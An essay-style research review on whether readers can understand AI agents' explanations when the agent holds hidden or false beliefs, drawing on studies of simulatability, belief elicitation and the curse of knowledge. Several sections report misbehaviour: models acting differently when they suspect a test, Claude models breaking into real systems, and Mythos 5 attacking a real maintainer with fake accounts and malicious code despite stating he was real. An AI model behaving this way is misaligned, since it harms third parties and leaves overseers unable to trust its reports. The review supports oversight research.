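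Web search doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model can find the right source and still misapply it. One problem about a four-dimensional spacetime was adapted from a paper about five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without changing them for four dimensions. Anyone who checked only whether the formulas matched the paper would have found nothing wrong.

### When a model suspects a test

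Developers and governments test models in staged situations with invented companies, servers and customers, and models often suspect that the situations are staged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported from China the next day.

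A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic also looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that linked the suspicion of a test to something the model chose to do, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% comes from a different test than the earlier percentage and can't be combined with it, but it is closer to what an overseer needs to know. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

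An AI's belief that its situation is not real can change what almost any of its stated reasons means. Suppose the agent in the certificate case knows the date, expects no automatic renewal and does not want to deceive anyone, but believes that the server is a mock-up. "No renewal is needed" is then quite reasonable, because no visitor would ever see the browser's warning. The engineer is unlikely to think of this fourth completion of the note, since she has never had reason to doubt that her company's server is real.

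The same suspicion of being tested can make an agent behave better. Suppose the agent renews the certificate and leaves a note giving its reason, that visitors depend on the site. If it suspects that evaluators left the expired certificate there as a test, the note omits the premise that mattered most. Based on the note, the engineer will expect the agent to renew other certificates too, including those it thinks nobody is checking.

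peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect of this kind. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and with it in 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference: 57% without and 53% with. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment, one so artificial that a model might well suspect a test anyway. If the result holds up, though, a statement from Fable 5.2 in a test that it avoided a shortcut because shortcuts are dishonest would be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

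People sometimes give a model a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. A reader who knew that the systems were real, and saw only Claude's plans for breaking into them, would have assumed criminal intent, even though the instructions had given Claude a reason to think the systems were simulated.

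### A stated belief that did not guide the action

A separate incident in July 2026 is harder to attribute to a false belief. The UK AI Security Institute had set Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it, and referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

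The obvious way to fill the gap is to assume that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The model continues a long task from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

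After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every run. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A belief can be defined as a proposition on which a model's answers and actions depend. Whether the maintainer was real affected Mythos 5's answers but mostly not its actions. Better information, the natural remedy for a false belief, changed what the model said but didn't stop the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" aimed at completing the task. For example, the model wrote that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all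 favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Another possible explanation for the gap between answers and actions is that training taught Mythos 5 to judge harm well when asked about it directly, but less well in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility but lack the training details needed to confirm it or rule it out. Under either explanation, an overseer who asks the model what it believes may get a true answer that doesn't fully explain what it did.

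### When the model is right and the reader is wrong

The follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that said so was correct. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A reader who thought the scenarios were real would have called these statements delusional.

Physicists made a similar mistake about the same model. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. Each correction raised the model's score by two percentage points on the 50-problem test.

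An examiner who relied on her own solution would have read Astra's working as a sound method with a mistake somewhere in it, and might have looked for the false premise behind it, when the false premise was her own. The physicists found this out because they had precise numerical answers to compare and experts willing to recheck them. An engineer who reads an agent's reasons for leaving a server alone usually has no such answers or experts.

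Two of the problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so an agent had to choose its own. Chandra and colleagues widened the marking scheme to accept the choices they had seen. The one problem Astra failed with web search also depended on knowledge the agent lacked. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the setter had started from the equation.

This doesn't mean an overseer should defer to the stronger model. Without web search, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Someone who had just learned that Astra was right about the experts' errors could easily have believed those rejections too.

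### Whether models can tell what their readers believe

A model could prevent many of these misunderstandings by spelling out the premises its reader doesn't share. To do that, it has to keep track of what other people believe, including beliefs it thinks are false. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built the KaBLE benchmark to test this ability (*Belief in the Machine*, 2024). Its tasks come in pairs, one with a true statement and one with a false one. In some tasks the model has to confirm what the user believes, and in others what a third person, Mary or James, believes. The hardest to follow are about what one person knows about another's knowledge.

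Suppose a user tells a model she believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. Suzgun and colleagues found that models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false.

Part of the trouble may be that the model takes the user to be asking whether her belief is correct. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) follows this up by replacing "believe" with other expressions, 18 verbs in all, and by telling models that they must, may or must not check the facts. It concludes that models' ability to navigate beliefs and facts depends on the phrasing.

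The stale date shows why false beliefs are the important half of the test. An agent that thinks it is December 2025 will see the engineer's true belief that it is December 2026 as false. Gemini 3 was in this position with Karpathy. It could have concluded that he sincerely believed it was 2025 and explained why it disagreed, but it accused him of trickery.

KaBLE is also easier than the task an explainer faces, because the KaBLE user states her belief, while the engineer never tells the agent what year she thinks it is. A model could answer every KaBLE question correctly and still leave the date out of its log because it has no reason to suspect that the engineer has a different year in mind.

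### How often a hidden belief causes the error

These cases show that hidden differences of belief occur and that in some cases they mattered. They don't show how often a model's mistakes come from such a difference rather than from a bad inference, because they aren't a representative sample. Karpathy's exchange became news because it was funny. The security institute investigated Mythos 5 because its behaviour was alarming, and Järviniemi and colleagues chose their excerpts of Mythos 5's reasoning for clarity.

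The physics problems come closer to a fair sample, since the experts did not choose them to make the models fail. But Chandra and colleagues describe the errors without counting how many had each cause, and the causes are hard to tell apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have believed that the five-dimensional formulas hold in four dimensions, or it may have known that they don't and failed to adapt them, and its working could look the same in either case.

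Researchers could estimate what share of a model's errors come from false background beliefs by correcting only the suspected belief in each case and running the task again. They would also need to rerun the task without the correction, because models vary from one attempt to the next. If 40 out of 100 errors disappeared with the correction and 15 without it, false beliefs would account for about 25. This is easiest when researchers have implanted the false belief themselves, because they know exactly what to correct.

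Even then, the correction may not work. If the agent still leaves expired certificates alone after the engineer tells it the date, a wrong belief about the date may not have been the cause, or the agent may have learned only to give the right year when she asks.

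## Filling the gap with the reader's knowledge

If finding out a model's beliefs takes this much work, a reader may prefer to rely on her own knowledge. Chen and colleagues chose that approach in 2023, when they told people how to predict a model's answers from its explanations. In their example, a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, and a reader has to predict its answer to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" Pigs are omnivores, so she expects a yes. But if the model classes pigs as non-omnivores, it can answer no without contradicting its explanation. The reader therefore has to decide whether to use human knowledge about pigs or the model's beliefs about them.

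Chen and colleagues have the reader fill gaps with her own knowledge, but she must accept whatever the explanation states, however wrong. One of their sample explanations gives an elephant's weight as about 1 pound and a macaque's as about 20, and concludes that the elephant could not easily win a fight. To predict the model's answer to whether an elephant can defeat a tiger, the reader takes the elephant's weight from the explanation and the tiger's, 300 to 500 pounds, from her own knowledge, and predicts that the answer will be no.

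### The argument and its premises

Chen and colleagues say they use human knowledge because probing the model's knowledge for each question would be "time-consuming and difficult". This can justify human knowledge only as a substitute for the model's, since it would give no reason to prefer the reader's beliefs if the model's were easy to look up. To show that human knowledge is the right standard, they also need the premise that an explanation is for its reader. They come close to stating it when they say that people have to use explanations to understand a model. If people with ordinary knowledge draw a wrong conclusion from an explanation, it has failed them, even if it fits perfectly with what the model believes.

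Finding out what a model knows takes less time than it did in 2023. Asking a model whether pigs are omnivores takes a second, and software can ask thousands of such questions. But somebody still has to notice which fact each prediction depends on. This is obvious with pigs, but the engineer with the certificate note would have to think of asking the agent for the date. The answer may also be a poor guide to what the model does. Claude Mythos 5, for example, said that its attack would harm a real person and attacked anyway. So the task is less "time-consuming" than it was, but still "difficult". Chen and colleagues suggest that a reader who could ask a model follow-up questions would get a better idea of what it "knows".

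Jacovi and colleagues support the premise that an explanation is for its reader. They call an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with a picture of the system that further observations don't contradict, so even an accurate explanation can fail because of what its reader assumes. But they also treat explanation as a process in which the reader revises her picture when an observation contradicts it, then looks again. If she predicted a yes about pigs and the model answers no, the obvious thing to revise is the belief about what pigs eat that she attributed to the model. On this account, the reader can reasonably start from her own knowledge, but she doesn't have to keep relying on it after the first contradiction.

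A better argument for the reader's-knowledge rule, which Chen and colleagues don't make, is that it would encourage developers to train models to state their false beliefs. Under the restriction, readers have to adopt any false belief the explanation states, so stating it doesn't lower the model's score. If the explanation leaves the belief out, readers make a wrong prediction and the score drops. A developer who trained a model to score well would therefore push it to write "pigs are not omnivores" in its explanation, where people could see the mistake. If readers already had the model's beliefs in front of them, the model could leave this one out without lowering its score.

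Readers disagreed even about whether they could make a prediction, which casts doubt on another of the argument's assumptions, that readers have much the same knowledge. In one example, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because they expected it to compare the two lifespans. Others thought they could not, because the explanation included nothing about turtles or sharks. To reduce the disagreement, Chen and colleagues told readers to make a prediction only if the explanation, together with common sense, entailed one.

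That instruction creates a problem in the chopsticks example. If pigs are not omnivores, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies nothing about whether pigs can. A reader who adopted the model's belief about pigs would have a second gap to fill before she could predict a "no", and would need another premise, such as that only omnivores can use chopsticks. Without one, she would have to set the question aside.

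### What the 2023 study found

Chen and colleagues calculate simulation precision only over the questions for which readers could make a prediction:

predictions that match the model's answer ÷ questions for which the explanation entails a prediction

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as the one about bacon sandwiches in Casablanca. In the other, they chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The two models also wrote the related questions, ten per explanation in the first task and six in the second. For each factual question, three paid workers who had passed a qualifying test made predictions.

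| Model | Type of explanation | Precision on factual questions | Precision on choosing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

The average on the factual questions was about 80%. The scores for choosing replies need more caution, because GPT-4 replaced the human readers on that task. When GPT-4 predicted its own choices, the reader and the model had the same knowledge. This may not have mattered much, since GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 5.5 points with human readers and 6.5 with GPT-4 as the reader.

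Precision does detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Plausibility and precision had almost no correlation (0.012). Noise in people's ratings does not explain this, because two people rating the plausibility of the same explanations agreed much more closely (0.388). Training models to write explanations that people like would therefore probably not make the models easier to predict.

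The models were less accurate at choosing replies than at answering the factual questions, yet readers could predict their choices better than their factual answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that precision depends on how complicated the model's decision process is. Missing beliefs might also explain the difference. A model can judge many pairs of replies by one criterion, such as which reply is more detailed, and a reader who knows the criterion can apply it herself. But each new factual question may need a new fact, which the model may have wrong.

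Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on two tasks. It summarised news articles, where everything it needed was in the article, and gave medical suggestions, where it had to draw on what it had learned in training. The researchers measured how much of what readers expected from an explanation appeared in the model's response to a similar case. For summaries, the share was 81% with chains of thought and 89% with post-hoc explanations. For medical suggestions, it was 51% and 59%, respectively. An explanation that mentions months of sneezing and a runny nose leaves out how the model's advice would change if the next patient also had a fever.

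Part of that difference may come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo also had to split each explanation into separate points, which it did correctly for 96% of the summary explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that this kind of test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. If so, it works less well on knowledge-based tasks, where an overseer most needs to know what a model believes.

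### Readers gain more confidence than accuracy

Readers might have predicted many of the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured the difference explanations made. Their 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They were told to predict what the model would say, whatever they thought the right answer was.

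With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering each question a second time, but that could have improved accuracy too, and accuracy barely changed. The sample was small, so the true gain in accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero.

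These accuracies are far below the 80% that Chen and colleagues reported, even though both teams drew on the same collection of factual questions. When GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions, as in the earlier study, Hong and Roth's participants were right only 46% of the time without the explanation and 47% with it. The most likely reason is that they had to guess every time. Readers in the 2023 study could decline to predict, and about four in ten questions dropped out of the score. An engineer overseeing an agent can't decline, because the agent will act on the next certificate whether or not its last note entails a prediction.

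Participants also wrote down how they reached their predictions. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model later applied. One participant read that some programmes in the United States give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and reasoned that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous". Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

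One kind of follow-up question added a fact or two that the original question had left out. Participants correctly predicted 76% of the answers to these without the explanation and 82% with it, the largest gain for any kind of question. The gain is small enough that chance could have produced it, but it would be expected if missing facts are a large part of the problem.

Readers also have to guess what else a model can do, and their experience of other people may mislead them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experiments in which people who saw how a person did at one task could predict fairly well how that person would do at another, but made poor predictions about language models. People also assume that the same questions are hard for models as for themselves. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that where mistakes have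 serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it, because its strengths don't match their expectations.

### How much the explanation contributes

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations gave AI predictors 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They took more care than Chen and colleagues to avoid test questions that depend on beliefs the explanation leaves out. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2023 samples, a model says that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The reader must then predict whether the model thinks a pea would balance a dollar bill. The sample answer is yes, because a bill also weighs about 1 gram.

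Mayne and colleagues object that a correct prediction depends on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which isn't in the explanation. Their own questions described, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and the follow-up changed at most two details, such as age. Most of their questions therefore had no such gap, whereas the 2023 study used human knowledge to fill it.

Even so, an explanation may help because it contains useful information about the problem, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The share of possible improvement fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Across the five families they compared, explanations from another family kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit.

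The remaining benefit, which comes only from a model's own explanation, is the paper's evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. It was positive in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models had no private chain of thought to copy from. But if a reader can get about nine-tenths of the benefit from another model's explanation, she learns mostly about the patient or the problem and little about how this model differs from others.

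Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that a larger share of the improvement in predictions was specific to the model. They had an AI judge predict models' answers to questions about short passages of text. When the judge was given chains of thought from one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its rate of exact predictions rose by 24.0 percentage points for that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for two other models' answers.

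The benefit may not extend to behaviour that surprises people, which overseers would most want explained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The original models' explanations helped none of the five AI predictors. After training, the models gave confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong. Those explanations helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones.

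Another difficulty is that AI predictors may barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had AI models predict how a text classifier would label biographies, film reviews and other short texts. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, predictors given only the label names, without examples or explanations, scored above 70%. They must therefore have given the same wrong label as the classifier in at least two-fifths of the cases it got wrong.

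The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the label "dentist" with words that count against it, such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used words that count in its favour, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Predictors scored 71.2% with either. When Poché and colleagues hid the label names so that predictors could not rely on them, the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed the hidden name.

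They caution that this does not prove the predictors ignored the explanations, which did produce small gains, most clearly when the labels were hard to tell apart. Still, an AI predictor that falls back on its own knowledge is applying the reader's-knowledge rule, even though nobody chose that rule and the knowledge is not a person's. In Hong and Roth's user study, an AI judge agreed with human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. A high score from an AI predictor may therefore reflect similar beliefs in the two models without showing that a person could have made the same predictions.

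### The curse of knowledge

People, too, have trouble putting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom demonstrated it in 2007 with a story in which a girl puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and goes out. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. Participants estimated how likely the girl was to look first in each container.

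The girl has good reason to look in the blue container. But when participants knew where the violin was, they rated the chance that she would look in the container that held it 11 percentage points higher. There was a further effect of 15 points when that container now stood where the blue one had been, which made looking there somewhat reasonable. Like these participants, the engineer knows the truth. Even if someone tells her that the agent believes it is December 2025, she may still expect it to act a little as though it knew the real date.

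This gives the reader's-knowledge rule some practical support, because readers will partly follow it whatever their instructions. The support is limited because participants still assigned the blue container average probabilities between 59% and 71%, so they could mostly reason from a false belief once they knew what it was. The engineer's main difficulty is that nobody has told her what the AI believes.

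Some AI models do better than people on this task. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated it for *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). GPT-5 gave the blue container a chance of about 100% whether or not it had been told where the violin was. When he asked it to predict people's answers for the blue container, it gave 80% to 85%, which underestimated how much their knowledge would distort their answers.

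Models find it harder to hold on to a false belief through a conversation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, for example, will work out 82 − 25 as 63 instead of 57. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the pupil's actual misunderstanding, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A real pupil should learn most from the targeted kind, so they scored each model as

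share corrected after targeted feedback − average share corrected after the other two

A model that corrected itself only after targeted feedback would score 1. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave the right answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.01. Any hint of a mistake was enough to make the models stop playing the pupil and solve the problem from their own knowledge. Do and colleagues had given them the wrong answer without naming the misunderstanding behind it, which made the role harder to play. Further training on examples of pupils who change their minds for the right reason raised scores by up to 0.56.

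Leaving a belief unnamed can't be the whole explanation, because even with explicit instructions, models use knowledge they should set aside. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. When asked what they said, the character mentions the mirror. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang wrote a second version of each scene with a different hidden fact. Eleven models with published settings used information spoken in a language the character didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When asked separately, most of them could correctly say that the character had not understood.

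Five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested rarely made this mistake. But changing the layout and wording of the scene raised the rate for two commercial models from near zero to 13 and 21 points. The reliable remedy was to give a model only what its character could have observed. By the same reasoning, an AI predictor standing in for someone with the agent's outdated date would do best if its prompt didn't reveal the real date, although it might still know that date from its training.

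### Putting the model's beliefs in place of the reader's

An invented study shows what a change of rule would do to simulation precision. A reader makes 100 yes-or-no predictions from a model's explanations, filling the gaps with her own knowledge, and 80 match the model's answers. Researchers then question the model about each missing fact, and she predicts again from the same explanations with its beliefs in place of hers. This repairs 12 of her 20 mismatches and breaks 3 of her matches:

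80 + 12 − 3 = 89

| | Matches using the model's beliefs | Doesn't match using the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches using her own beliefs | 77 | 3 |
| Doesn't match using her own beliefs | 12 | 8 |

The pea and the dollar bill can illustrate the repairs. Suppose the model's figure for the weight of a bill is 5 grams. It compares the weights, as described in its explanation, and answers that a pea would not balance a bill. The reader knows that a bill weighs about 1 gram, so she predicted the opposite answer. Once she has the model's figure, she predicts its answer correctly. In these 12 cases the model followed the reasoning in its explanation, and the reader lacked only a piece of information that the model had used.

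In the 3 broken matches, the reader's first prediction was right by luck. If the model again believes that a bill weighs 5 grams but this time answers that the pea would balance it, the reader predicts that answer correctly only because she uses the true weight. With the model's figure she predicts wrongly, which shows that the model's answer doesn't follow from its stated method and its own belief. In the other 8 mismatches, neither the reader's beliefs nor the model's lead to the model's answer. The stated method may not be the one the model used, or the researchers may have recorded a belief that the model doesn't act on.

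The 80% figure measures how well the explanations work for a reader with ordinary human knowledge. The 89% figure measures how often the model's answers follow from its stated reasons combined with its own beliefs, provided the researchers have identified those beliefs correctly. The figure an overseer needs depends on what she wants the explanation for. If she used the 80% figure to measure the model's consistency, she would count 20 failures instead of 11 and miss 3 of the 11.

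The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The new beliefs changed 15 predictions, 12 of them from wrong to right. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, 12 or more would have helped only about 2% of the time.

The extra nine points should not be credited to the explanations, however, because the reader now has more information. Suppose that, without any explanations, she could have predicted 70 of the answers from her own knowledge and 85 from the model's beliefs. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the explanations achieve (80 − 70) ÷ 30, or 33%, of the possible improvement in the first case but only (89 − 85) ÷ 15, or 27%, in the second, even though precision is higher.

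## Filling the gap with the model's own beliefs

An engineer who asks why the agent left the certificate alone wants to understand a decision the agent has already made. If the agent left it alone because it thought the date was December 2025, that false belief should fill the gap. The true date doesn't explain the decision, because the agent never used it. This is the best argument for the model's-knowledge rule, but it supports filling the gap only with beliefs the model relied on, which Ennis called used assumptions. A model may be able to state many other facts correctly without having used them in its decision.

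The rule is easy to abuse because an interpreter can invent a false belief to fit almost any odd conclusion. If the agent renewed a certificate that runs until 2031, the engineer could suppose the agent thinks it is already 2031. So she needs evidence for the belief besides the explanation she is trying to repair.

### Unstated beliefs that decide an answer

Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020), in *Leap-Of-Thought*, collected such evidence from RoBERTa, a language model tiny by today's standards. They told it, for example, that mammals have belly buttons and asked whether a whale has one. The answer depends on a premise they left out, that whales are mammals. They also asked the model about each missing premise separately, to find out what it believed.

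The model might have remembered some of the answers, so they wrote further questions about invented properties, such as whether a toucan is "a group-1". The answer could depend on whether toucans have wings, a fact the model had to supply. When all its beliefs about the missing facts favoured the right answer, it was right 95.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66.3% when its beliefs conflicted, and to 7.1% when they all favoured the wrong answer. The only possible answers were true and false, so in that last group the model gave the answer its false beliefs supported 92.9% of the time. A reader who filled the gaps with the true facts would have attributed nearly all the answers in that group to bad reasoning.

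Talmor and colleagues then told the model the correct fact wherever it had one wrong, which was about a fifth of the time. Accuracy on the invented properties rose from 76.9% to 94.1%, so the corrections removed about three-quarters of the errors. But RoBERTa was an easy case, because the researchers had built every question around facts they could list and had trained the model to make exactly this kind of inference. Filling the gaps would be harder for an engineer reading a log, who has no list of the facts that mattered.

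### What counts as a belief

Talmor and colleagues treated the model's answer to a direct question as its belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than an answer. They look for a state inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, and they give four criteria for calling it a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

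The first is accuracy, which means that most of the sentences the state marks as true should be true, on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to charity, in which someone interpreting an unfamiliar language starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, which would be closer to Grandy's principle of humanity and more lenient toward a model that believes an outdated date. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They plan to establish a method on true beliefs and then use it to look for false ones.

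Coherence requires that the beliefs fit together and stay the same when reworded. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published method for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. The method therefore hadn't found what the model took to be true.

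Uniformity means the same kind of state marks truth across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, finding the model's beliefs about one subject wouldn't show researchers where to look for its beliefs about another. Use means the model relies on the state when it produces an answer. If researchers alter the state so that it no longer marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella.

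The criteria help describe otherwise puzzling cases. When one of van Adrichem and colleagues' models names one year but chooses verbs that imply another, its belief about the date is not very coherent. Claude Mythos 5 stated that the maintainer was a real person and attacked anyway, so that belief did badly on the criterion of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can identify stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. One of their reasons, that language models only produce text and make no long-term plans, is much less convincing now that agents run servers and leave long records of their decisions. Another reason still holds. Economists find out what people believe by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, and nobody knows whether these rewards motivate a model.

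Some philosophers think a language model has no beliefs to fill the gap with. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and beliefs, most of them implicit. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. What she said is false, even if everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat, so her beliefs must help determine what she said. They argue that a language model has no such beliefs, because it receives text as numbered fragments that often don't match units of meaning, the number for "bat" is the same in either sense, and its training rewards only predicting the next fragment. If they are right, the certificate note expresses no argument, so no premise is missing from it.

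One reply is that a model can borrow meanings from the people who wrote its training text. Someone who has read only one unreliable web page about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, even if what they say about him is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a meaning requires an intention to borrow it. In Saul Kripke's example, a man who hears the name Napoleon and gives it to his pet aardvark has taken the word without its reference.

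Their account of how models work is easier to dispute. "Bat" enters the model as the same numbers in both senses, but each layer then mixes in information from the words before it, so the internal state for "bat" soon depends on what the sentence is about. A system might also track the truth even if it was trained for a different goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas.

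The engineer doesn't have to settle any of this to predict what the agent will do with the next certificate. She only needs the agent to have a stable disposition that connects its answers with its actions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models have such a disposition. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players try to identify a secret werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They prompted the model in 16 ways for each case, sometimes asking, for example, how likely the patient was to have the disease, and sometimes asking it to make a decision or take a bet.

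They then tried to summarise everything the model had said about a case in one number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

log-odds of a yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). For each prompt, α measures how readily the model says yes and β, which must be positive, how closely its decision follows the belief. Only z can vary from case to case. If a model answered each prompt on a different basis, no single number would predict its answers.

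For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could work out z from some of the answers and then rank the cases on the remaining prompts correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The predictions also held up for subjects and types of prompt they had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that models believe anything.

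### Eliciting a belief with questions

Once the engineer suspects the date, she can approach it from several directions.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer if the agent thinks it is 2025 | Answer if it expects automatic renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What year is it? | 2025 | 2026 |
| Paraphrase | What year will it be in two years' time? | 2027 | 2028 |
| Consequence | How old is a backup from June 2025? | Six months | Eighteen months |
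| Counterfactual | If this server had no scheduled jobs, would you renew the certificate now? | No | Yes |

The direct question is a better start than it used to be. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, asking the best models once for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers together. The remaining questions check whether the agent uses the belief it states. If it gives the year as 2026 but calls the backup six months old, it may have learned only the right reply to one question.

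An agent with the hidden motive could give every answer in the last column, because it knows the date and can use a renewal job as a convenient excuse. These questions are therefore better for telling two honest mistakes apart than for telling a mistake from a lie. Asking the agent to find the job would help. An honest agent would find none and renew the certificate, while one that wants the certificate to lapse would need a new excuse.

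Which copy of the model she asks also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then questioned copies of each run. About half the variation in the copies' stated probabilities came from which run they continued. A fresh conversation with the same model may therefore reveal a different belief from the one behind the note. If the engineer has saved the agent's state from when it wrote the note, she can put each question to a separate copy. Then, if a question gives the answer away by mentioning December 2026, it influences only the copy she asked.

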